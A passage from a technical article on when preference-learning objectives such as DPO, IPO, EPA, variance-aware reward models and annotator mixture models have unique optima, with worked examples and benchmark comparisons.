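Adding $\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ to the loss prevents this. The RLHF penalty has the arguments in the opposite order. The divergence used here becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to any response that the reference policy can produce. For a free policy over finitely many responses, the loss then has exactly one optimum whatever the data, just as it does for free scores with a ridge penalty. Setting the derivatives to zero shows that every uncompared response keeps exactly its reference probability. In the example of one win for A, with $\beta = \gamma = 0.1$ and equal reference probabilities, the optimum gives A 66.6%, B 0.06% and C 33.3%.

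Fisch and colleagues call this version pessimistic DPO. They also propose distillation, which fits a reward model and then trains the policy with a squared loss to make $\beta h_\pi$ match the fitted reward gap. Every target is finite, and the pairs don't need human labels, so a developer can generate as many as needed to link the responses. Their proof that distillation recovers the RLHF optimum assumes that the pairs cover all possible responses.

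They tested the methods on summaries, using training sets of 30,000 comparisons in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. A separate reward model supplied the labels and judged the results. When the longer summary won at most half the time, all the methods that used distillation did significantly better than DPO. Pessimistic DPO without distillation, the method with the guaranteed optimum, did no better than the distilled methods. On helpfulness data without an artificial length bias, the best distilled version beat DPO in 49.7% of direct comparisons and lost in 46.9%.

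### A squared loss and the links it needs

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimisation (IPO) as a remedy. RLHF with Bradley-Terry rewards in effect maximises the log-odds of winning, which have no upper limit. Raising a response's chance of winning from 50% to 60% counts as much as raising it from 98% to 98.7%. IPO instead maximises the chance of winning against a response drawn from a sampling distribution $\mu$, minus the usual KL penalty. Since this chance lies between 0 and 1, the penalty always has some effect.

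The corresponding loss for a set of comparisons is

$$\sum_n \Big(h_{\pi,n} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, a single win moves the log-odds by 5, which multiplies the odds by about 148. Seven wins out of ten move the log-odds by 2, which multiplies the odds by 7.4. IPO avoids the infinite gap, but ten wins out of ten have the same effect as one.

Their uniqueness theorem assumes that $\mu$ and the reference policy can produce exactly the same responses, and considers only policies with that same set of possible responses. The loss then has one global minimum and no other local minima. The proof writes the policy in terms of logits $s(y)$, which are log-probabilities before normalisation. The quadratic part of the loss is

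$$\sum_{y,y'}\mu(y)\,\mu(y')\,\big(s(y)-s(y')\big)^2,$$

which is zero only if all the logits are equal. Adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change the policy.

For finite data, the IPO loss sums only over the compared pairs, and the same argument gives a unique optimum exactly when the comparisons link all the responses. Maximum likelihood also requires a chain of wins in both directions between any two responses. IPO doesn't, because its squared loss increases in either direction away from its target. IPO can therefore have a unique optimum when the labels are unanimous, but not when the compared pairs are unconnected. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) gives an example with three responses, only two of which appear in the data. IPO determines the ratio of those two responses' probabilities but leaves the third's probability free. If the reference policy never produces the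 third response, giving it any probability makes the KL penalty in the original objective infinite but doesn't change the IPO loss.

A unique optimum can also change oddly when data is added. Suppose C beat B and B beat A, once each. With $\beta = 0.1$, IPO puts C's log-odds against A at 10. If C then beats A too, it falls to 6.7, because the new comparison has a target of only 5. Fisch and colleagues prove the general result for longer chains.

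The IPO optimum also depends on which responses people see. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He et al., 2026) shows that sampling the better responses more often can widen the gaps between them. Suppose three responses have true Bradley-Terry rewards of 1.42, 0 and −1.42, equal reference probabilities and $\beta = 0.1$. If $\mu$ produces all three equally often, the optimal odds of the best against the second are about 12 to 1. If $\mu$ produces the best 80% of the time and the others 10% each, those odds are about 18 to 1. With unlimited Bradley-Terry data, DPO's optimum would be the same under both sampling schemes.

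### An energy-based model with a unique estimate

Hong, Zhang and colleagues' main objection to DPO is that its loss may not have a unique minimiser (*Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model*, 2024; final version at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning). The intended policy is the only one whose implicit reward equals the true reward plus a constant for each prompt, a condition they call slope-1 linearity. They show that if some response never appears in a comparison, any minimiser of the DPO loss is one of many, so training may not reach the intended policy.

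This is correct for finite data, as the example with C shows, but it is not an unavoidable defect of the Bradley-Terry model. If true preferences follow that model with finite rewards, unlimited comparisons that link all the responses determine every reward gap, so the intended policy is the only minimiser. Chen and colleagues prove that DPO has a unique optimum when sampling covers every response in a finite set. (Existence also requires that no group of responses always beats the rest.)

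Hong and colleagues replace the pairwise model with the probability that a response is the best of all possible responses:

$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')}}.$$

This is an energy-based model, in which the probability $p(y\mid x)$ of a response is proportional to the exponential of its reward (the negative of its "energy"). Fitting the model involves replacing the reward in this formula with the implicit reward $r_\pi = \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which gives a distribution $q_\pi$. The expected log-likelihood $\sum_y p(y\mid x)\log q_\pi(y\mid x)$ is highest only if $q_\pi = p$. Taking logarithms of both sides then shows that the implicit reward equals the reward plus a term that depends only on $x$ (slope-1 linearity), so the estimate is unique and is the intended policy.

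The sum over all responses is too large to compute. Their practical loss, Energy Preference Alignment (EPA), replaces it with a small sample:

$$-\log\frac{e^{r_\pi(x,y^+)}}{e^{r_\pi(x,y^+)} + e^{r_\pi(x,y^-)} + \sum_k e^{r_\pi(x,y_k)}}.$$

The $y_k$ are "weak negatives", mostly unsuitable responses that the developer takes from other prompts in the same training batch. Without them, EPA is identical to DPO. They add information that DPO lacks, since people would almost never prefer an answer to a different question. In a preliminary experiment, Hong and colleagues found that DPO gave such mismatched responses implicit rewards not much lower than those of ordinary rejected responses.

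### Does the guarantee survive finite data?

The theorem uses the true distribution $p$ over all responses, which is equivalent to having unlimited observations of which response is best. With finite data, the fitted distribution is still unique, but a response that nobody chose has zero probability and no finite reward, as in a Plackett-Luce model fitted only to winners. If we observe only one best response per prompt, the optimal policy always produces that response. DPO does not determine the probability of unseen responses, but this model sets it to zero, so this model's unique optimum may be very different from the intended policy.

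Preference data also don't record which response is the best of all. EPA treats the winner of a comparison as an approximate draw from $p$. Suppose people compare random pairs of the three responses with true rewards of 1.42, 0 and −1.42. The first response wins 58% of all comparisons and the second wins 33%, but their probabilities of being the best of all three are 77% and 19%. Fitting the energy-based model to unlimited pairwise winners gives a gap of 0.56 between these two responses instead of 1.42. Hong and colleagues used data in which the preferred response was the best of four, which should improve the approximation, though four responses are still very few.

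The practical EPA loss does not have a unique minimum. For one comparison, the loss is zero for any policy that gives some probability to the preferred response and none to the rejected and mismatched ones, even if the policy gives nearly all its probability to responses that appear nowhere in the data. Adding weak negatives rules out more responses, but the theorem that the approximation error vanishes requires unlimited samples and a suitable way of choosing the negatives. Hong and colleagues don't show that their mismatched responses meet the theorem's condition, and they describe EPA as an empirical approximation.

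The exact model has a problem too. The assumption that people could consider only finitely many responses best, with true rewards of minus infinity for the rest, makes the denominator of $p$ finite. But training starts from the reference policy, where every implicit reward is zero, so each response adds 1 to the denominator of $q_\pi$. With infinitely many responses, that denominator is infinite and the fitted model is undefined. Limiting the length of responses would solve this.

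### What the benchmarks measured

Hong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the UltraFeedback data, which GPT-4 rated. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a GPT-4 judge picks the model's answers over GPT-4 Turbo's on 805 prompts, with and without a correction for answer length. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 scores answers from 1 to 10.

| Training data and method | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate | MT-Bench |
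|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.16% | 5.47% | 6.44 |
| Pairs: DPO | 17.43% | 15.24% | 7.55 |
| Pairs: IPO | 12.97% | 10.13% | 7.31 |
| Pairs: EPA | 19.20% | 19.26% | 7.71 |
| Four responses: Plackett-Luce DPO | 15.95% | 14.68% | 7.57 |
| Four responses: EPA without weak negatives | 17.30% | 16.25% | 7.50 |
| Four responses: EPA | 22.03% | 21.44% | 7.58 |

EPA had the highest score in every column for both kinds of data, but some of the leads are small. A plain win rate near 18% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. The researchers also chose each method's checkpoint by its MT-Bench score and then reported that same score.

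The results give little support to the idea that EPA works because it approaches the unique optimum. If that were the reason, more negatives should help. With pairs, raising the number of weak negatives from two to six lowered the length-controlled win rate from 19.20% to 16.63%. With four responses, eight weak negatives gave the best win rate, 24.54%, but an MT-Bench score of only 7.19. Adding a constant margin to DPO raised its win rate to 22.33%, above plain EPA's, although a margin doesn't give separated data a finite optimum. EPA with the same margin reached 23.00%. The weak negatives probably help because they discourage the model from producing irrelevant text, which would be useful whether or not the optimum is unique.

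### When DPO and reward-based training agree

DPO and RLHF have the same unique optimal policy if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model with finite rewards, unlimited comparisons link all the responses, and the policy can represent the optimum. RLHF must also fit its reward to those comparisons and find the best policy for that reward exactly. With finite data, the two methods still have the same set of optima if the policy and the reward for each response are unconstrained, and both leave the same probabilities undetermined. They differ in practice because the reward model and the policy are different networks, which generalise differently and stop training at different points.

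*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) claims that a further condition is necessary, that the RLHF-optimal policy gives the preferred response of each pair a higher probability than the rejected one. This contradicts the paper's own formula, in which the optimal log-odds equal the reference log-odds plus the reward gap divided by $\beta$, whether the result is positive or negative.

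Suppose the reference policy gives A odds of 1 to 1,000 against B, people prefer A 70% of the time, and $\beta = 0.5$. RLHF multiplies the odds by $(7/3)^2 \approx 5.4$, so B remains much more probable. Although the condition fails, DPO has exactly the same optimum with enough data, because its loss is lowest when $\sigma(0.5\,h_\pi) = 0.7$.

The example shows that the preferred response can remain the less probable one under either method, which users may not expect. This can happen because both methods change the odds relative to the reference policy. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, add that both responses can lose probability while their ratio moves in the preferred direction. Yang and colleagues' alternative adds constraints that favour the preferred response in absolute terms. These may be desirable, but they change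 the objective of RLHF rather than restore a lost equivalence.

The condition that the policy can represent the optimum is more important. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that if the policy can't represent the true reward, DPO's solution depends on how often people compare each pair, even with unlimited Bradley-Terry data. For example, three responses might have true rewards of 0, 1 and 0 and equal probabilities under the reference policy. If the policy has a single weight $\theta$ that gives them implicit rewards of 0, $\theta$ and $2\theta$, up to a shared constant, then comparisons of the first two responses favour $\theta = 1$, but comparisons of the last two favour $\theta = -1$.

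If 90% of the comparisons are between the first two responses and 10% are between the last two, DPO's optimum is $\theta \approx 0.78$. Reversing the proportions gives $\theta \approx -0.78$. Each optimum is unique because the loss is strictly convex in $\theta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy at $\theta \approx 0.78$ makes the third response over 2,000 times as probable as the second, although the second has the highest true reward. RLHF with the true reward and the same restricted policy would give $\theta = 0$ in both cases, because any other value lowers the second response's probability and increases the KL penalty.

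For a neural policy, the uniqueness in this example is no longer guaranteed, because the loss need not be convex in the weights. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) therefore assumes that the DPO loss for unlimited data has a unique minimiser. It also requires the comparisons to cover informative pairs. If all the candidate responses to a prompt are near-duplicates, more comparisons among them can't determine how the policy should treat different responses.

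## What if noise or tastes differ between responses and annotators?

If noise or tastes differ, many sets of rewards can fit equally well, even with unlimited comparisons. When the noise levels are unknown, different combinations of rewards and noise variances can produce the same choice probabilities. When annotators want different things, their pooled comparisons can look the same as those of indifferent annotators. Ratings, or rankings of several responses, can restore uniqueness in some of these cases.

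### A separate noise level for each response

Some responses divide people more than others. A joke may delight half its readers and offend the rest, while most people would judge a train timetable alike. Thurstone's model can represent this by giving each response its own standard deviation $s_i$ as well as its own mean score $r_i$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right).$$

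Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study reward models of this kind, in which one network outputs both the mean and the standard deviation. They prove that two changes leave every probability the same: the usual shift of the means, and multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number, which cancels in the fraction. This multiplier can differ from prompt to prompt.

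Unlike the shift, the multiplier affects RLHF. Doubling every mean has the same effect on the trained policy as halving $\beta$, so if each prompt's multiplier were arbitrary, the strength of the penalty on that prompt would be too.

With three responses there is a further ambiguity. Three means and three standard deviations make six parameters, and fixing the shift and the scale leaves four. The comparisons determine only three probabilities. All three fits below make A beat B 69% of the time, B beat C 69% of the time and A beat C 84% of the time:

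| Fit | Means of A, B, C | Variances of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 3, 0 | 18, 18, 18 |
| 2 | 6, 3.5, 0 | 6, 19, 30 |
| 3 | 6, 2.5, 0 | 30, 19, 6 |

In fit 2, for example, the gap between A and B is 2.5 and the standard deviation of the difference is $\sqrt{25} = 5$, so A wins with probability $\Phi(0.5)$.

The choice between these fits matters if a developer uses the variances. Fang and colleagues tested a cautious reward equal to a low quantile of each response's distribution. At the 5% quantile, B ranks above C under fit 2 (−3.7 versus −9.0) but below C under fit 3 (−4.7 versus −4.0). No pairwise data could determine which fit to use.

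More responses help because $K$ responses give $2K-2$ free parameters and $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise probabilities, so the probabilities outnumber the parameters from five responses on. This still doesn't guarantee a single solution, since if all the means are equal, every pairwise probability is 1/2 whatever the variances are. Full rankings carry more information than pairs, and here they distinguish the three fits. The order A, C, B has a probability of 21% under fit 1, 19% under fit 2 and 24% under fit 3.

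### A curved ridge, or no maximum at all

A beats B when $r_A + s_A\varepsilon_A > r_B + s_B\varepsilon_B$. If the standard deviations $s_A$ and $s_B$ are unknown, this condition is not linear, because it multiplies unknown parameters by the noise. The proof of concavity for fixed variances needs linear conditions, so it doesn't apply here.

The likelihood is also not concave. If it were, every point between two maxima would also be a maximum. Suppose the observed frequencies are exactly those in the example, so that fits 2 and 3 both maximise the likelihood. Halfway between them, the means are 6, 3 and 0 and the variances are 18, 19 and 18. A then beats B with probability 68.9% instead of 69.1%, and the likelihood is slightly lower. The maxima lie along a curved ridge, and the starting point determines where on the ridge an optimiser stops.

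Free variances can also remove a maximum that fixed variances would guarantee. Suppose A beat B in seven of ten comparisons, B beat C in seven of ten, and A beat C in only six of ten. These data satisfy Ford's condition, so with equal, fixed variances there is one finite optimum, with a log-likelihood of −19.58. If the variances are free, the likelihood rises as A becomes ever noisier relative to B and C. The fitted probabilities approach 65%, 70% and 65%, and the log-likelihood approaches −19.06 without reaching it. Making C ever noisier instead gives the same limiting log-likelihood. This happens because the model requires that, if A has a higher mean than B and B has a higher mean than C, the probability that A beats C must exceed the smaller of the probabilities that A beats B and that B beats C. The observed win rates violate this constraint, and the fit can approach the constraint's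 boundary only through extreme variances.

### Two extra labels for each response

Fang and colleagues remove the ambiguity by adding ratings. Each response receives two yes-or-no labels, for whether its noisy score exceeds a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a higher threshold $\tau_2$. If it exceeds them with probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$, let $z_1 = \Phi^{-1}(q_1)$ and $z_2 = \Phi^{-1}(q_2)$. Then

$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s z_1.$$

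If the thresholds are −1 and 1, a response that passes the first 84% of the time and the second 50% of the time has mean $r = 1$ and standard deviation $s = 2$. A single threshold would determine only the ratio $(r-\tau_1)/s$. Two thresholds determine both $r$ and $s$ because the distance between them sets a unit of measurement, which comparisons lack.

They also show that, with unlimited labels and bounded functions, the loss on the labels grows at least in proportion to the squared errors in the mean and the log standard deviation, so the true functions are its only minimiser. With finite data, the error shrinks at the rate $n^{-\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$, where $n$ is the smaller of the number of comparisons and the number of labelled responses, $\alpha$ measures smoothness and $d$ is the number of features. The theorem applies to the exact minimiser of the combined loss and doesn't guarantee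 that training a network finds it.

This theorem relies heavily on its boundedness assumption. Suppose each response had a free mean and standard deviation and a single pair of labels. If a response falls between the thresholds, its likelihood keeps rising as its standard deviation shrinks towards zero. If it passes both, the likelihood keeps rising with its mean. A finite optimum may therefore not exist, even though the labels identify the parameters.

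In the experiments, another reward model or a language-model judge supplied the labels, with thresholds set at quantiles of their scores. The learned standard deviations may therefore reflect how those scores vary among similar responses more than how much people disagree.

With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and about 8,000 MultiPref comparisons, Bradley-Terry reached 71.7% accuracy on RewardBench, and the Gaussian model without the extra labels reached 73.2%. Adding the labels raised the Gaussian model's accuracy to between 78.4% and 82.1%, depending on the judge. On another test, PPE-P, Bradley-Terry scored 59.3% and one of the labelled versions scored 58.2%. None of the baselines received the extra labels, so the gains could come from the information about quality in the judges' labels as much as from identifiability. Low-quantile rewards also selected better responses than the mean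 did, according to a separate reward model, which is stronger evidence that the variance is useful.

### A noise level for each prompt

A more modest relaxation of Bradley-Terry gives every response to a prompt the same noise scale but lets the scale vary between prompts:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x,A)-r(x,B)}{q(x)}\right).$$

The probability depends only on the ratio $\Delta/q(x)$, where $\Delta$ is the reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses. To separate $\Delta$ from $q(x)$, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, use annotators' statements of how strongly they prefer a response. They convert each stated strength into a known margin $m$ in reward units and use the score $(\Delta - m)/q$ in the model.

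Their theorem shows that these scores determine both the scale and the gaps if and only if one cannot assign a number to each response so that every margin equals the preferred response's number minus the rejected one's. Suppose A beats B by 1, B beats C by 1, and A beats C by 2. The numbers 2, 1 and 0 reproduce all three margins, so the scale remains unknown. If the third margin is 1 instead, no such numbers exist. Adding the first two scores and subtracting the third then cancels the reward gaps and leaves $-1/q$, which determines the scale.

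This result applies to known scores, but annotators supply only a direction and a strength label. A single comparison can never satisfy the condition, and most prompts in Khorasani and colleagues' training data had only one distinct pair of responses. If such a prompt had its own free scale $q$, fitting would push $q$ toward zero or infinity. With the reward gap held fixed, the loss keeps falling as $q$ shrinks to zero if the gap is larger than the margin, and as $q$ grows without limit if the gap is smaller.

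They therefore use one network to predict the scale for every prompt from the prompt's features. They restrict its output to between 1/2 and 2, set its geometric mean to 1 and penalise departures from 1. To obtain the gaps, they train five auxiliary policies, each on four-fifths of the prompts, and score every comparison with the policy that wasn't trained on its prompt. They then freeze the scale and train the final policy. These restrictions keep the scale finite but don't make it a measure of human noise. Khorasani and colleagues say it may also reflect errors in the auxiliary policies.

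Their best version, trained from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, won 68.0% of comparisons with DPO on 400 HelpSteer3 prompts and 65.3% on 800, counting ties as partial wins. On AlpacaEval, its length-controlled win rate was 21.6%, against 16.4% for DPO. This version also uses the margins and divides each response's log-probability ratio by its length, so the learned scale may not be the only reason for its lead over DPO.

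### Annotators with different rewards

So far the noise differed but everyone shared the same mean scores. Now suppose the population contains $H$ types of annotator, that type $h$ makes up a share $\omega_h$, and that it has its own rewards $r^{(h)}$. If annotator $a$ made several comparisons, the log-likelihood of a Bradley-Terry mixture is

$$\ell = \sum_a \log \sum_{h=1}^{H} \omega_h \prod_{n \in a} \sigma\big(r^{(h)}(y_n^+) - r^{(h)}(y_n^-)\big).$$

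The product is taken over the comparisons made by one person, who belongs to the same type throughout. If the records don't show who made each comparison, every comparison has to be treated as coming from a separate annotator, so each product has only one factor.

Swapping the labels of two types, along with their shares, leaves the likelihood unchanged. Because of this "label switching", every optimum with $H$ different types has $H!$ equivalent copies, or 24 for four types. The copies are harmless because they describe the same population, just as swapping hidden units in a neural network leaves its function unchanged. But they rule out a concave log-likelihood, since halfway between two copies the types can merge into one that fits worse.

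Some local maxima group people differently. Suppose 50% of people favour A, 30% favour B and 20% favour C, and each person chooses among the three ten times, nearly always picking their favourite. A model with two types has to represent two of these groups with one type. Merging the supporters of B and C fits best. But an optimiser that has already merged the supporters of A and C can get stuck there, because the type for B's supporters explains C's supporters even worse than the merged type does, and no small change improves the fit.

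### Opposite tastes that look like indifference

Suppose half of the annotators give A, C and B scores of 2, 0 and −2, and the other half give them −2, 0 and 2. The first half prefers A to C with probability $\sigma(2) = 88\%$ and the second half with probability 12%, which averages to 50%. The other two pairs also average to 50%. If the comparisons don't record who made them, their probabilities are the same as if everyone found all three responses equally good.

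Rankings reveal the difference. Under Plackett-Luce, either type puts C first with probability

$$\frac{1}{e^{2} + 1 + e^{-2}} \approx 12\%,$$

compared with 33% under indifference. C comes second in 77% of the rankings, because it is the middle option for everybody. The average log-likelihood per ranking is −1.40 for the true mixture and −1.79 for indifference, which is also the point halfway between the mixture and its label-switched copy.

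Pairwise comparisons are also enough to tell the two populations apart if the records show which answers came from the same person. If each person compares A with C and C with B, 39.5% of people prefer A in the first comparison and C in the second, whereas 25% would under indifference.

A 50-50 split may also come from indifference that a forced choice conceals. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether observed disagreement comes from such indifference, from lasting differences in taste, or from both. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that anonymous preferences are not enough to determine the average reward in a mixed population, which matters for anyone who fits one reward to everybody.

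### How much must each person report?

In their survey of the Bradley-Terry model, Fang and colleagues call mixtures "notoriously difficult to analyze". Some of the difficulty arises because identifiability has two meanings. A mixture is strictly identifiable if no two populations that differ by more than relabelling give the same probabilities. It is generically identifiable if the exceptions form a set of measure zero, so parameters drawn at random from a continuous distribution would almost surely avoid them.

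*Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) assumes that everyone ranks all the responses. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (Zhao and Xia, 2019) extends the analysis to people who rank or choose among only some of them. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) answers the long-open question of whether mixtures are identifiable from anonymous pairs. In the table, $m$ is the total number of responses.

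| Each person reports | Number of types | Total responses | Identifiable? | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pairwise preference | 2 | 5 or more | Generically | Zhang and colleagues |
| The best of three | 2 | 4 or more | Generically | Zhang and colleagues |
| A pairwise preference or a ranking of three | 2 | Any number | Not strictly | Zhao and Xia |
| A ranking of four | 2 | 4 or more | Strictly | Zhao and Xia |
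| A full ranking | $k$ | $2k-1$ or fewer | Not strictly | Zhao and colleagues |
| A full ranking | Up to $\lfloor (m-2)/2 \rfloor!$ | $m \ge 6$ | Generically | Zhao and colleagues |

Zhao and Xia also prove strict identifiability for two types if people rank their top three, if some people rank their top two and others compare pairs, or if people choose the best from sets of two, three and four.

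Pairwise comparisons require five responses, which is consistent with a count of parameters. Two types with $n$ responses have $2(n-1)$ free scores and one unknown share, which makes seven unknowns against six pairwise probabilities when $n = 4$, and nine against ten when $n = 5$. The equations are non-linear, so counting alone can't show how many solutions they have. Zhang and colleagues therefore rewrite the model as a system of polynomials. If one suitable set of parameters yields exactly two solutions, the true one and its relabelled copy, then almost all sets do. They check such a set by computer for five responses and then add responses one at a time, since the two scores for each new response satisfy linear equations once the rest are known.

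The opposite tastes in the example are one of the exceptions, however many responses there are, because every pair splits 50-50 when half the population has any scores $r$ and the other half has $-r$. Populations close to an exception can be nearly as hard to recover. If the same two types make up 51% and 49% of the population, A beats B 50.96% of the time and beats C 50.76% of the time. Distinguishing those frequencies by two standard errors takes about half a million comparisons of each pair.

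Rankings of three responses also have exceptions. Suppose each person's strengths for responses A, B and C sum to 1, with B and C equally strong. In one population, half the people give A a strength of 0.2 and half give it 0.8. In another, 30% give it 0.08 and 70% give it 0.68. Both populations rank A first 50% of the time, second 22.2% and last 27.8%, and treat B and C alike. Every ranking therefore has the same probability in both populations, so even unlimited data could not distinguish them. Adding more responses exactly as strong as B and C doesn't help if each person still ranks only three.

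This matters when interpreting the types. Zhao and colleagues point to an earlier study that fitted four voting blocs to an Irish election with five candidates. Strict identifiability fails with four types and five candidates, and the generic guarantee begins at six candidates, so a different set of blocs might have fitted the ballots equally well.

### Do rankings of three suffice?

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) considers infinitely many users who each supply a finite amount of data. It concludes that pairwise comparisons don't identify the users' latent preferences, but that rankings of three or more responses do, even if the rankings are incomplete. Both conclusions seem to conflict with the table.

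The results on pairs are compatible because Zhang and colleagues assume exactly two types and at least five responses, and they allow exceptions. Their positive result doesn't carry over without the limit on types. With three types and five responses, the model has 14 free parameters but only ten pairwise probabilities.

The two populations that rank A first half the time are a counterexample to the claim about rankings of three if scores are unconstrained, each person supplies one ranking and no exceptions are allowed. A guarantee from rankings of three must therefore change at least one of these conditions, for example by tying rewards to features, collecting several rankings from each person or excluding exceptional populations. Zhang and colleagues exclude exceptional populations. They need only each person's favourite of three, provided that there are two types and at least four responses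 in all.

These results favour developers asking annotators to rank four responses when two types of annotator seem plausible, and keeping annotator identities in any case. The theorems also assume that many people judge the same set of responses. Most prompts in preference datasets have only one comparison, so fitting a mixture of reward networks has to rely on patterns across prompts, which these theorems don't cover.

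### Expectation-maximisation for annotator types

Since we don't know in advance which annotator belongs to which type, expectation-maximisation (EM) alternates between guessing the types and refitting the rewards. Suppose the current guess has two equally common types, with scores of (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 0, 1) for A, C and B. An annotator of the first type would prefer A to C and C to B with probability $\sigma(1)^2 = 0.53$, and an annotator of the second type would do so with probability $\sigma(-1)^2 = 0.07$. EM therefore assigns someone with these preferences 88% to the first type and 12% to the second.

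The next step fits each type's rewards to everyone's comparisons, weighted by these percentages, and sets each type's share to its average percentage. With free Bradley-Terry scores, each of these weighted fits is an ordinary concave problem. A full round never lowers the likelihood of the mixture.

That doesn't guarantee that the algorithm finds the best mixture. If both types start with identical rewards, every annotator gets the same percentages and the two fits stay identical. Other starts can end at local maxima like the one that merges the supporters of A and C. Researchers usually run the algorithm from several starting points and keep the best result, which helps but doesn't prove that they have found the best mixture.

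A mixture model may also have no optimum. Suppose ten people each compare A with B twice, and five choose A both times while five choose B both times. A single reward model has a unique optimum, where the gap between the scores of A and B is zero and the log-likelihood is −13.86. With a mixture of two types, the log-likelihood approaches −6.93 but never reaches it as one type's gap goes to plus infinity and the other's to minus infinity. The pooled data satisfy Ford's condition, but once EM sorts people by taste, each type's data are separated. A ridge penalty on the scores would keep them finite but would not remove the local maxima.

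Published accounts differ on how far to trust EM. Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2016 that a variant for Plackett-Luce mixtures converges to the maximum-likelihood estimate. In 2019, Zhao and Xia wrote that it was unclear whether most EM algorithms approach the true parameters as data accumulate. The later caution is safer, because EM can converge to the wrong point even if the likelihood never falls. Both papers propose moment matching instead, which chooses the parameters whose predicted frequencies for selected rankings are closest to the observed ones. For two types, they prove that this estimate approaches the true parameters, and they found it much faster than EM. However, the proof applies to the closest match overall, and the distance being minimised is not convex either.

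Chidambaram and colleagues adapt EM to DPO by training one language model for each type, so the refitting step is itself non-convex. To produce a single policy for everyone, they minimise the largest regret across types, where a type's regret is how far the policy falls short of the best policy for that type. If EM has merged two groups into one type, regret is measured for their average, and the resulting policy can suit the smaller group poorly.

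## What does a unique optimum mean when preferences do not fit the model?

When preferences do not fit the model, a unique optimum is the one set of scores that comes closest to people's real preferences for the particular mix of pairs they compared. The earlier proofs of uniqueness depend on the shape of the likelihood and the pattern of comparisons, not on whether the model is true, so a false model can have a unique optimum too. But if people compare a different mix of pairs, the new optimum may rank the same responses differently.

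### The optimum depends on which pairs people compared

Let $\eta_{ij}$ be the true probability that response $i$ beats response $j$, and let $q_{ij}$ be the share of all comparisons that are between these two. With unlimited data, the average Bradley-Terry loss per comparison is a constant plus

$$\sum_{i<j} q_{ij}\, D\big(\eta_{ij} \,\|\, \sigma(r_i-r_j)\big), \qquad D(\eta\,\|\,p) = \eta\log\frac{\eta}{p} + (1-\eta)\log\frac{1-\eta}{1-p}.$$

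$D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and fitted probabilities for one pair, and it is zero only if the two are equal. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* proves this decomposition for any source of comparisons. The optimum is the Bradley-Terry model with the smallest average divergence. The average is weighted by the shares $q_{ij}$, so a pair that nobody compared does not affect it.

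Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. No scores can reproduce all three probabilities, but each of these sampling schemes has exactly one optimum once the scores must sum to zero:

| Pairs compared, equally often | Scores of A, B, C | Prediction for the omitted pair | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | None omitted | |
| A–B and B–C | 0.41, 0, −0.41 | A beats C 69% of the time | 40% |
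| B–C and C–A | −0.41, 0.41, 0 | A beats B 31% of the time | 60% |

A ranks first under the second scheme and last under the third. Both fits are perfect on the pairs that people compared, so testing them on more comparisons of the same pairs would not reveal a problem. If people compare all three pairs, and compare A–B as often as B–C, A ranks first when A–C makes up less than a third of the comparisons and last when it makes up more.

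The same probabilities can arise even if no individual has circular preferences. For example, 60% of people could be split equally among the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, while the other 40% choose at random.

More data bring the estimated scores closer to the optimum, but they don't make the model fit the preferences. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* tests this with two artificial sets of preferences among 16 items, one that follows Bradley-Terry and one that doesn't, constructed to have the same best-fitting scores. With 131,072 comparisons, the typical error relative to those scores was 0.098 in the first case and 0.073 in the second, so the estimate was at least as close to the optimum when the model was wrong. But the fitted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points in the first case and 6.6 in the second. Scores that remain stable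 as the sample grows are therefore not evidence that the model is right.

### What preferences must look like for the model to hold

Bradley-Terry log-odds are differences between scores, so they must cancel around any three responses:

$$\log\frac{\eta_{AB}}{1-\eta_{AB}} + \log\frac{\eta_{BC}}{1-\eta_{BC}} + \log\frac{\eta_{CA}}{1-\eta_{CA}} = 0.$$

Wills and colleagues show that preferences with probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 follow the model exactly when this sum is zero for every triangle. In the 60% cycle, the sum is $3\ln 1.5 \approx 1.22$. A larger network doesn't help, because any function that gives each response a single score has to satisfy the condition. The condition is demanding because $n$ responses have $n(n-1)/2$ pairwise probabilities but only $n-1$ free scores, as Fang and colleagues point out in their survey of the Bradley-Terry model. With 100 responses, there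 are 4,950 probabilities and 99 free scores.

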